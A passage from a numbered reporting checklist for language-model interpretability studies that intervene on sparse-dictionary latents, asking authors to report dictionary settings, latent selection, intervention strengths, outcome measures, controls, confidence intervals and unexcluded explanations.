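3. **Dictionary.** Give its width, L0, training text and number of training tokens, and say whether the result held in other dictionaries.
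4. **Latents.** Say how many candidates there were, how you chose the ones you tested, and whether you tested any at random or in groups.
5. **Intervention.** Give the formula, the tokens and all strengths, including those that broke the text. Express the size of each change relative to the length of the activations.
6. **Outcome.** Report a continuous measure as well as the text, and say how the model generated its answers.
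7. **Prompts.** Give the number of independent prompts and the results for each kind. Say on how many of them the latents fired.
8. **Controls.** Report the same test for a supervised direction, for a behaviour that some latent is known to control, and for random latents or shuffled labels.
9. **Uncertainty.** Give a confidence interval and the smallest effect that would matter, chosen in advance. Correct for the number of latents tested and for any early stopping.
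10. **Remaining explanations.** Go through the list of possible causes and say which ones the study didn't rule out.
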